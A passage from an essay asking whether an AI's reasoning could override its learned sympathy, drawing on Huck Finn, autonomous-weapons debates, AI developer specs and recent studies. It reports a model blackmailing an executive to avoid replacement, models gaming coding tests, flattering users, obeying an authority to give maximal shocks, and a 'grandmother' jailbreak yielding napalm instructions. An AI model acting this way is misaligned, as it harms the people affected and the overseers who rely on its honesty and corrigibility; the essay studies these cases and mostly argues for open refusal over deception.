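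Stopping also usually leaves more options open. After lying to the slave hunters, Huck could still have told somebody about Jim the next day if he decided that he had been wrong. If he had told them the truth, he could not have taken it back. A pause gives people time to find out more, which matters most when they suspect that their principles or their feelings have misled them.

This advantage disappears when delay causes harm. The mother can take a minute to calm her child, but if she is still holding him that evening, he has gone a day without treatment. If the traveller in Williams's example refuses to shoot, he kills no one himself, but twenty people die instead of one. It is also not always obvious which choice is harmful. The people who moved Sheri up the list felt they were simply being kind, because they never heard from the children who would wait longer.

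## Could an AI's explicit reasoning outrun the sympathies it learned from people?

Huck learned his principles from his town and developed his sympathy for Jim on the raft. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets both from text that people wrote. It learns how a caring person responds to someone in trouble, and how to argue from a principle to a conclusion. If the second ability grew much faster than the first, a model might reason its way to something cruel, and what it had learned about caring might not stop it.

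### How a language model acquires both

Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* describes how language models are usually trained. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, while the training process repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful or kind. It may respond to a question by repeating it, and it can continue a hateful text as readily as a gentle one.

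To predict what people will write, it helps to know what they feel, since an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, argue in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that models learn to represent emotions for this reason. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and found distinct internal patterns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These patterns emerged in pretraining, and later training changed them only selectively. When the researchers artificially strengthened a pattern, the model's moral answers shifted in the expected direction. Models therefore have something corresponding to care before they are trained as assistants.

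Developers then train the model on examples of good responses to instructions. Next, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a separate "reward model" to predict these preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

This feedback affects how a model responds to people in trouble. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after this later training, giving both versions a message from a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot really listened. The earlier version said it was honoured by the user's trust before gently expressing concern, while the later version said directly that the isolation was a warning sign. The two versions mostly preferred the same tasks, but the later one was less likely to choose harmful ones.

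Many recent models also write out a chain of steps before they answer or act. Developers strengthen this explicit reasoning by giving models problems with checkable answers and rewarding the chains that reach the right answer. A developer or user can give the model principles to reason from, such as a hospital's rules for which patients to treat first.

### What "learned sympathy" can mean

"Learned sympathy" here means a trained disposition to respond to others' suffering as a caring person would. Bennett defined sympathy as a feeling, but a model could have learned sympathy whether or not it feels anything.

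Sofroniew and colleagues found a way to look for the internal side of such a disposition. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. To find the pattern characteristic of fear, for example, they recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories about fear and subtracted its average activity across all the emotions. They could then look for that pattern elsewhere.

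When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for a bad back, the fear pattern grew stronger as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although only the number in the message changed. The researchers also wrote twelve messages that suggested different emotions without naming them. In one the user's dog had just died, and in another someone was breaking into the user's flat. The pattern for "loving" became active just before the model replied to each one.

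Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, stresses that none of this shows whether models feel anything. Unlike human moods, the patterns follow whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, whether the user's, the model's or a story character's, and they do not seem to persist as grief does. But a disposition can stop a model from doing harm without involving feeling.

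### The argument for worrying

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI to distribute a scarce painkiller and tells it to send each dose where it will add the most healthy years of life. The AI reasons that patients recovering from surgery heal faster when they are not in pain, so treating them adds healthy years, while patients who will die within the week have none to gain. It therefore sends nothing to the dying patients, and they die in agony. The conclusion is cruel, even though the rule sounds humane and each step seems to follow.

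A model that read about one of these patients begging for relief would probably respond well, because novels, memoirs and nurses' accounts describe many such scenes. But this AI may see only a row of figures about the patient, with a zero in the column for healthy years. Sympathy learned from examples may weaken as cases look less like those examples, while a rule still applies to any case that fits its terms. The AI can therefore reason from a rule about cases that no longer evoke its learned sympathy.

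Further training could make this worse. A computer can check millions of answers to mathematical problems, but judging whether a model has shown enough concern for someone is slower and more open to dispute. Developers may therefore find it easier to improve a model's reasoning than its concern for people. Later models would then be better at following an argument but no more likely to stop when it led to a terrible conclusion.

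People can reason like this too, as Jonathan Edwards did when he concluded that the saints would feel no pity for the damned. But Edwards thought this pity would end in the next world, whereas an AI that distributes painkillers would act on its conclusion the same day.

Millière supports part of this argument, since he thinks current training gives models only shallow dispositions to respond safely to particular prompts. But he draws almost the opposite lesson about reasoning. People can often resolve a conflict between norms by thinking about which matters more in the situation, and he thinks even models trained to reason explicitly can't. Clarke similarly thought Huck needed to think more about right and wrong, not less. On this view, the hospital's AI has reasoned badly, because a better reasoner would have noticed that the rule leaves out pain. That may be true, but the AI would also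 have to treat pain as a reason to question the rule, and it might not.

A little evidence suggests that reasoning models can be less cooperative. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which AI agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that did not. Agents based on models trained to reason chose the one without punishment and exploited it, while agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the one with punishment and cooperated. This fits the worry, but free-riding in a game is very different from cruelty, and the models may have differed in more than how they reasoned.

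### The argument against

Models also learn to reason from human writing, and people who write about dying patients usually mention their pain. If a model reasons as people do, its reasoning about such patients should therefore include their pain too. Concern for the patients would then already be part of the reasoning, so sympathy would not have to interrupt it from outside.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe a case in which a model's reasoning seems to have been accompanied by something like indignation that favored the same conclusion. A user wanted features that would keep young, low-income players spending money in a mobile game with elements of chance. As the model listed the ways this would exploit vulnerable people, its internal pattern for anger became active, and it then refused. Huck, by contrast, sympathized with Jim but could not find any argument for helping him.

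Models also seldom reason from one principle throughout. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models judge about 1,200 moral scenarios in four written steps. Another model then estimated which of five ethical theories dominated each step. The dominant theory changed in 55 to 58 percent of the transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18 percent of the four-step answers kept to one theory. A reasoner that considers consequences, then duties, then character has several chances to notice that something is wrong. In a smaller experiment with six models, restricting them to a single theory reduced their accuracy from about 61 to 53 percent.

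But Huang and colleagues told the models to consider several perspectives at the third step, and a four-step argument is short. An AI that applies one rule thousands of times on its employer's instructions might behave more like Edwards.

Human writing also contains careful arguments for cruelty, such as Himmler's against making exceptions. A model that learned from people how to argue has presumably learned from these arguments too. Because of its human origins, its reasoning will probably often include some concern for others, but that concern may not extend to everyone or outweigh a rule.

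### Emotion and conduct

To find out whether the emotion patterns affect what a model does, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened them while it worked, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads emails revealing that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. This gives the model an opportunity to blackmail him:

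| Change to the model's internal activity | How often it blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% |

The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. They found a similar effect on programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Cheating rose from about 5 percent when they strongly suppressed desperation to about 70 percent when they strongly increased it.

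These results show that a state resembling an emotion can change what a model does. Learned sympathy would have to do the same to restrain the model, but the results don't show that it does, since neither desperation nor calm is concern for Kyle. They also make it harder to trust a model's explicit reasoning as a guide to what causes its behavior. When the researchers increased desperation, the model sometimes cheated after reasoning that looked composed and methodical and showed no sign of desperation.

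Emotion can also change a model's moral judgments when it shouldn't. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 disputed situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They made two extra versions of each, adding a positive emotion to one and a negative emotion to the other. For example, a person buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, and feels joy in one version and remorse in the other. Seven models rated each action's acceptability from 1 to 7.

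Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, moved by an average of 1.21 points upwards and 1.15 points downwards. In a second set of cases, about what people deserve, adding emotion led models to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones up to 20 percent of the time. Human raters showed no such systematic shift, and larger models shifted less than smaller ones.

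Emotion has less influence on the more capable models in this study, but the emotions are those of the person acting, not of anyone who might suffer. A good judge would mostly ignore such emotions, so the result gives little support to the worry that an AI's reasoning could outrun its sympathies. It would be troubling if larger models also responded less to a victim's pain, but the study did not measure that.

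### Fine reasons and ordinary choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models' moral justifications with their choices. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas. Another model sorted the more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. It placed 86 percent of the answers in the top two stages, where only about 20 percent of people's reasoning typically falls.

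Most models' choices broadly matched their justifications. But some appealed to universal principles and then chose what someone concerned with approval or rules would choose. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling". It was greatest in three mid-sized models and smallest in two of the largest models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

These models roughly reverse Huck's case, since they gave noble reasons for conventional choices, while he did something much better than his conventional reasons required. A conventional choice isn't always worse, and the result depends on how another model classified each answer by stage. Still, if a model's stated reasons don't determine its choices, a terrible argument might not lead to a terrible act. The smaller gap between reasons and choices in the two reasoning models may therefore be reassuring only as long as their arguments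 are good.

The gap can be much larger when models have to act. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) first tested models on 200 written dilemmas that offered a dishonest shortcut. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, never chose it, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so twice. The models then worked on 120 coding tasks, each with a test that contradicted the rest of the task. Gemini cheated in all 120 and Kimi in 83, by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test. Kimi admitted this in 70 of its 83 cases, explaining the problem and asking the team to correct the test, while Gemini never did.

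Nobody suffered in these tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about sympathy. But they show that we can't learn whether an AI would withhold painkillers from dying patients just by asking it.

### Models in Milgram's experiment

Milgram's obedience experiment comes closer, because it puts a victim's suffering in conflict with an instruction. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2022) had an early model simulate the participants. Of 100 simulated people, 75 continued to the strongest shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants. The simulation tested how well the model could imitate people, rather than what it would do itself.

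In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 models in the role of the person giving the shocks. A simple program played the experimenter and the learner. The model had twelve buttons for increasingly strong shocks, and the experimenter could urge it to continue up to five times after it refused. Each model went through each of eight versions of the experiment 30 times, for a total of 2,640 runs.

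In the version closest to Milgram's, the models pressed the last button in 65 of 330 runs, or 20 percent. Three small models accounted for 63 of those 65 runs, while Kimi-K2.5 never pressed the last button in any version. Some models expressed distress but pressed the buttons anyway, as did many of Milgram's participants.

In another version, the researchers removed each model's earlier comments from the record it could see, leaving only whether it had pressed or refused each time. The number of runs that reached the last button rose from 65 to 105. DeepSeek-V3 had never pressed it when it could see its comments, but pressed it in 18 of 30 runs when it couldn't. Perhaps these comments expressed concern for the learner, and seeing them helped the model stop. That would support the view that a model's explicit words can carry its sympathy. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models also tend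 to continue whatever pattern they see, and a bare list of presses is an easy pattern to continue.

The experiment's software also accidentally increased obedience. Models often refused without following the required format, and the program then discarded the refusal and prompted the model again, so some shocks came from models that had already refused.

Another team found much higher obedience. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes 80 runs with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Kimi. The researchers told the models a real student was in the next room. In 79 percent of the runs, the model continued to 450 volts. Afterwards the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones, and Ben-Zion concludes that they knew they were doing wrong.

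The ratings do not quite show this, because someone can think a stronger shock is morally worse than a weaker one and still think the experiment justifies both. When a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers also told it to imagine being human. The models were probably trained on many descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so some may have been acting out the part of a participant from those descriptions.

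Both experiments show that models may give in when an authority tells them to continue, even after expressing concern for the victim. Because the instruction to continue comes from the authority, neither experiment shows a model reasoning its way to cruelty.

### Four failures in a model

The four ways sympathy can fail in people have rough counterparts in models. A model may overrule its learned sympathy, as the models in the shock experiment seem to have done when they expressed distress but still pressed the button. We can't be sure they overruled anything, because a model can write distressed words that have no influence on what it does.

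A model may also attend to its own predicament instead of the victim's. When Sofroniew and colleagues increased desperation in the blackmail test, the model wrote that it was about to be permanently destroyed and that threatening Kyle was its "only chance to survive". It treated Kyle's affair as "leverage", not as something whose exposure would hurt him. Arendt thought Himmler redirected his men's pity towards themselves. Nobody had to do this to the model, because the scenario gave it a predicament of its own.

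A model has no nation or race to favor, but it may sympathize more with its user than with people who never write to it. Increasing the "loving" pattern made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. When one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model called this a "profound gift". This kindness was bad for the user, but in the painkiller example it could be worse for other people. The hospital managers write to the AI every day and the dying patients never do, so the AI could come to care less about the patients without anyone teaching it that they matter less.

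Finally, a model may have nothing to restrain it. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for nervousness, the model blackmailed Kyle more often and expressed few moral reservations. It reasoned that blackmail was "ethically justified", partly because it would protect marriages from infidelity. Without steering, the model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when it went ahead. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing reasoning outrun sympathy, because the model constructed a moral argument for a cruel act and then carried it out. But the researchers had to alter the model to get this result, and they suppressed nervousness rather than sympathy.

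These failures would need different remedies. A message from a dying patient might change the decision of an AI that had heard only from managers, but it would probably have less effect on one preoccupied with its own survival.

### Reward-seeking instead of sympathy

When a model does something kinder than its stated principles require, its learned sympathy may have overridden them, as Huck's did, or it may simply have learned what earns high scores. Kasat and colleagues argue that training rewards answers that appeal to human rights or to preventing harm, so a model can learn to make such appeals whether or not those principles guide what it does. Researchers could test for reward-seeking by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then observing which it does. If versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewards, that would suggest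 that training was teaching the model to seek high scores.

So in a model, reward-seeking may compete with both sympathy and principle. An AI could ignore the healthy-years rule and send painkillers to dying patients because it expected a grader to reward compassion. If it came to think the grader counted only healthy years, it would stop sending the painkillers. It would resemble Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. Reward-seeking could also explain why a model does something cruel after reasoning well about why it shouldn't.

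### Testing the worry directly

No experiment has directly tested whether a model's reasoning can override its learned sympathy. Existing studies measure how emotions affect a model's conduct, compare its reasons with its choices, or put it under pressure from an authority. None gives a model a plausible principle that leads through many steps to a cruel act and then tests whether concern for the victim stops the model from committing the act.

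Earlier research did not fill this gap either. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral competence. Of these, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and only two used situations that changed in response to what the model did. Almost all the papers used cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out. By the review's count, only one required models to find those facts in a raw stream of information. Noticing that a column of zeros means patients are dying is a much harder test than answering a question that describes their pain.

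The painkiller example could serve as such a test. Researchers would take copies of one model from several points in its reasoning training and have each run the distribution system for a simulated month. The cruel conclusion would follow from the rule in one step in some runs, and in others only after ten or twenty steps through forecasts, budgets and earlier decisions. The patients would sometimes appear only as numbers and sometimes in a message from a nurse. Researchers would record where the AI sent the doses as well as what it wrote.

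Researchers would need comparisons to interpret the results. In one, an equally long chain of reasoning would lead to a harmless decision, such as cancelling a drug that does nothing. A model that refused here as well would just be wary of long arguments. In another, sympathy would count against the right decision, such as giving a frightened child a painful injection that will save her life. A model that refused this would be like Bennett's mother if she had kept the doctor away.

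The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the model's internal pattern for compassion, one of the 171 emotions Sofroniew and colleagues studied. If learned sympathy is what stops the model, weakening the pattern should make it send fewer painkillers to the dying but should not affect the harmless decision. To check for reward-seeking, they could tell the model in half the runs that its grader would count only healthy years.

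If explicit reasoning can outrun sympathy, cruel decisions should become more common as the chains of reasoning grow longer and as reasoning training continues, especially when the patients appear only as numbers. If sympathy instead continues to shape the reasoning, the model should mention the patients' pain however long the chain is, and should send some doses anyway or ask the managers to change the rule. The hardest part would be making the hospitals convincing, because a model that recognised the scenario as a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the blackmail scenario, might send the painkillers for that reason alone.

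## Should an AI be built so that sympathy can stop it?

People were arguing about whether autonomous weapons need compassion before chatbots were good enough to raise the question. These weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on them in a report, *Losing Humanity*, partly because they thought soldiers' feelings protect civilians. They imagined a mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children were playing, whereas a robot might detect only two armed figures. The two groups also feared that a dictator with robots would no longer have to worry about troops refusing to fire on their own people.

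The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, replied that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He listed revenge for heavy losses, frustration, and pleasure in the power to kill among the causes of war crimes, and a robot need not feel any of these. It also need not protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of its target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin thought it premature to ban such weapons before anyone knew whether they could protect civilians better than soldiers do, but he supported a moratorium.

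The two sides were mostly talking about different emotions. An engineer might hope to leave out anger and fear and keep something that functions like compassion. But a soldier who wants revenge for his friends is often grieving for them, and Himmler appealed to sympathy for German soldiers when he defended working women to death. So a machine that sympathised only with its own side could be as dangerous as an angry one.

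By Arkin's standard, a good robot obeys the laws of war better than soldiers do. Such a robot would have refused the order at Józefów, but the people who gave that order would also have chosen the robot's rules. Compassion also sometimes spares people whom the law allows soldiers to kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and the law allowed him to fire, so a robot that followed it perfectly could have shot the man. Orwell later wrote that he held back partly because a man holding up his trousers "isn't a 'Fascist'" but visibly a fellow creature.

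### Where the weapons debate stands

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) sides with Arkin. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. Real soldiers are nothing like this, and he thinks the weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people ever have.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) still appeals to compassion, and quotes the UN Human Rights Committee's concern about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". But it also argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of a human life, so it violates people's dignity when it decides to kill them. According to a passage quoted by Common Dreams, an American news site, this objection would hold even if the weapons never made a mistake.

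If that is right, learned sympathy would not make it acceptable for a machine to kill, since the machine still would not be a living being that understands what it is doing. The objection has much less force against a machine that declines to kill, because being spared by something that feels nothing does not harm anyone's dignity.

Governments have not settled the matter. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense rejected Anthropic's refusal to let it use the company's AI for fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). At a conference in Geneva in November, 128 countries could have started negotiating a binding treaty, as Brazil and six others had proposed. The countries decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and others opposed negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls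 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, a group of experts will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

### Inhibitions against clever reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in a series of blog posts in October 2008 that people need inhibitions that hold even when they have an argument for going ahead. He thought humans had evolved to come up with sincere justifications for whatever benefits them. Someone who concludes that he must seize power for the good of the tribe, for example, will usually also enjoy having it. So when a person finds a convincing argument for doing something terrible, his reasoning is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a rare exception. Yudkowsky used the term "ethical injunctions" for rules against doing such things even when they seem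 right.

He then applied the idea to an AI whose programmers have not finished giving it its goals. Suppose the AI works out that it can best achieve its present goals by hiding its thoughts from the programmers. If they learned only that their AI had decided to deceive them, they would conclude that they had probably made a mistake in its goals. The AI can draw the same conclusion, so it should treat its decision to deceive them as evidence that it is broken, and stop.

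Yudkowsky did not think every possible AI would need such rules. He allowed that an AI with no built-in tendency to be corrupted by power might be right to kill one innocent person to save five, though he refused to say the same of himself. The case for inhibitions in an AI therefore rests on doubt about how its goals turned out. There is ample reason for that doubt with language models, because they learned to reason from humans, whose self-serving justifications worried Yudkowsky.

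But an injunction can be a bad rule. Huck's town had taught him a prohibition on stealing slaves that was firm enough to withstand any argument he might have thought up on Jim's behalf. Sympathy stopped him from turning Jim in. A rule against abandoning a friend would have stopped him too, but nobody in St. Petersburg would have taught him to apply it to Jim.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

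Anthropic trains Claude on a long document describing the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the version published that January, says that this document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic adds on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit the document.

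The January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because judgment can adapt to new situations. It favours firm rules where mistakes would have very serious consequences, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where people could manipulate the model if it had no firm commitment.

That text allows Claude to reach unusual moral conclusions in its thinking. When Claude acts, however, Anthropic wants it to behave conventionally by default and to respect values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those values, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it looks. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument. The guidance would also help with the hospital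 AI that sends no painkillers to the dying, because hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to leave people in agony when medicine is available.

Agreement among people is the check on the reasoning here, and Huck's case shows its weakness. Everyone he knew agreed that Jim was property. Humanity at large would have been a better guide than his own town, but a model can't consult people who left no writing, and enslaved people in Missouri left much less of it than their owners did. Sympathy for the person in front of it could sometimes help a model see what the majority has missed. Anthropic does not rule this out, since it wants Claude to have genuine care as well as conventional habits, but that care will matter most when the convention is cruel.

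Anthropic also distinguishes refusing from taking over. In the January text, Claude may disagree with the people it works for, including Anthropic, and may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation, or decline to take part as a conscientious objector would. It may not lie to them, sabotage the work or resist correction. By the same standard, a soldier could refuse to shoot but could not quietly disable everyone else's rifles. Even a refusal can overstep if Claude uses it as leverage to get its way on something else, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in order to avoid taking part, not to steer the outcome.

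OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, says the company wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI now organises the Spec around five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines care as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following relevant norms and doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI describes another of the five, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation of its approach. A chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict.

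The companies seem to differ more in emphasis than in what they would have a model do. Both want a model to notice who might get hurt, and neither wants it to act as a vigilante. OpenAI told its models in an earlier version of its Model Spec not to become enforcers of law or morality, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about hard cases. Hard cases matter for sympathy because it's much easier to tell a model to care about people than to show it what to do when caring conflicts with an instruction.

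### Reminding a model of its commitments

Anthropic has also tried giving Claude something like a conscience that it can consult. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's meetings with scholars, clergy and philosophers about how good character forms. In one session with scholars of neuroscience and character, the group kept returning to the part that other people play. A mentor, for example, can act as an external conscience to turn to when under pressure to betray one's own values.

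Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude called it just before actions with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When researchers built the tool into the way Claude made decisions, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several of the company's internal tests. Anthropic gave no figures, and said it was still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

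The difference matters because a reminder can only be as good as the commitments in it. Reminders from Huck's conscience made him readier to give Jim up. In chapter 31, Huck paused and remembered their time on the raft, and that saved Jim. If the tool works mainly by giving a model time to take in facts about the people its action will affect, it could help even a model with bad principles. If it works mainly by reminding the model of its commitments, it could make such a model more consistently cruel.

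Researchers could separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing to call the tool. Some copies of the model would get a tool that returned only a blank line, and others would get the reminder without any call or pause. A third group could get a neutral list of everyone the next action would affect. If that list worked as well as the reminder, the tool would be working by directing the model's attention to people rather than by reminding it of rules.

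### Fake pity and biased pity

A model that responds to suffering gives people a reason to fake it. In 2023 a user persuaded a chatbot on the messaging service Discord to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a late grandmother who used to describe the process at bedtime. A user who invents a sick child could presumably get a sympathetic model to do many things it would otherwise refuse.

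The risk depends on what sympathy can make the model do. The napalm trick worked because the model handed over a recipe. If sympathy could only make a model stop and check, a liar would gain a delay, which is worth much less. But a landlord could still use a sad story to hold up a tenant's complaint, so the model would need to recognise that stopping can also hurt people. Manipulators also use clever arguments, and a model unmoved by sympathy would have one fewer defence against a user who argued it step by step into something vile.

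Biased sympathy is a harder problem. Huck pitied a slave owner he had never met and felt nothing for Jim's wife and children. A model could likewise stop acting against people who write well, or who write at all, and continue acting against the rest. It would then be merciful but unfair, like the people who moved a sick girl up a waiting list. Letting sympathy stop the model but never prompt it to act would not remove the unfairness, because being spared is also a benefit.

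Developers can test for this bias by giving a model the same case with a different name, dialect or nationality and seeing whether it still stops. They can also have it search for similar cases whenever pity makes it stop, so that when one person's moving letter stops it, it also protects people who never sent one. A model with no sympathy would avoid this bias only because it would stop for nobody.

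### Huck's lie

Huck saves Jim by lying. If he had openly refused to answer the slave hunters, they would have rowed over and looked. So anyone who admires Huck and also wants an AI never to deceive its overseers has to explain why the AI shouldn't lie as Huck did.

One problem with letting an AI lie out of compassion is that an overseer can't see its motive. From outside, it looks just like an AI that lies because its training went wrong, and Yudkowsky's argument applies to both. A developer who tolerates compassionate lies therefore has to accept not knowing which kind of AI it has. Compassion can also be mistaken. If a model stops for the wrong person, someone can correct it as long as it discloses that it stopped. Otherwise, the mistake persists until it does enough damage for someone to notice.

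Huck was also one boy, and he couldn't appeal to anyone who might have changed the law. Thousands of copies of a model may be doing the same job at once, which makes open refusal far more powerful. The few policemen who refused at Józefów left plenty of others to do the shooting, but copies of a model would tend to refuse together. The people in charge would then have to find another way to do the cruel thing, or do it themselves.

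None of this helps if the overseers are as bad as the slave hunters. They could retrain a model that refused, and an honest model would let them. A rule against deception relies on the people overseeing AI being, on the whole, easier to correct than an AI acting in secret. That seems reasonable while nobody can reliably check a model's motives, but the same rule would have been bad for Jim, whom Huck protected by lying.

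### A family's heating

Suppose a city uses an AI caseworker to run a fund that pays for poor households' heating. The fund's rules require the AI to cut off any household that has not returned an income form within 60 days. One January afternoon it reaches the file of a woman with a four-month-old baby and a son with asthma. She missed the deadline because she was in hospital with the baby. That night's forecast is nine degrees below freezing.

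The AI can easily reason its way to cutting her off. The fund is limited, so every exception takes money from somebody else. Most people who miss a deadline have some excuse, so an exception for her would mean exceptions for nearly everyone. Himmler argued against exceptions in the same way. The argument is harder to resist here because the rule has a decent purpose.

If sympathy makes the AI hesitate, it still has to decide what to do:

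| What the AI does | The family that night | What the manager knows | If the AI has misjudged the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Has no heating | The AI applied the rule | A child may be seriously ill before anyone notices |
| Refuses openly | Keeps its heating unless someone else cuts it off | The AI refused, and why | The manager can overrule it |
| Asks a human | Keeps its heating while the case is on hold | The facts, and how soon she must decide | The manager can correct it before it takes effect |
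| Records that the form arrived on time | Keeps its heating | Something false | Probably nobody finds out |

Complying is the worst choice for the family, even if the AI sends a kind letter with the disconnection notice. Asking the manager is usually the best. It takes her a few minutes, and she may know something the AI doesn't, such as an emergency grant that would cover the month. But asking works only if someone answers in time, so the city should decide beforehand what happens when nobody does. The sensible default is to leave the heating on, because an overpayment is easier to correct than the harm a night in the cold could do to a child. If the rules instead require the heating to go off at six o'clock whether or not anyone has replied, asking only delays the choice, and the AI should decline to send the order.

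Falsifying the record protects this family as well as anything else would, but it is bad for other families. Suppose 1,000 households are due to lose their heating that month, and the cold would endanger someone in 60 of them. The AI spots 40 of these because they wrote in to explain. It also stops for 10 households that are in no danger, some of which made up their stories. It misses the other 20 endangered households, which did not write.

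If the AI asks the manager about all 50 cases and each takes her 12 minutes, she spends ten hours on them. She rejects the 10 that don't hold up and learns that four out of five of the AI's warnings were sound. That is a strong reason to change the rule so that nobody with a baby or an ill child loses their heating in freezing weather, which would also protect the 20 households nobody had noticed. If the AI falsifies the 50 records instead, the manager sees 50 forms that seem to have arrived on time, so she has no reason to change the rule, and the 20 households lose their heating. If an auditor later finds the false entries, the city may also accuse the 40 families of fraud.

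The manager may also read the file and tell the AI to cut the family off anyway. The AI can then decline, explain why, and leave her to send the order herself. She will have to do it knowing about the baby, and some people who would let a machine do such a thing would not do it themselves. If she does send the order, the family will spend the night without heating, which the AI could have prevented by lying.
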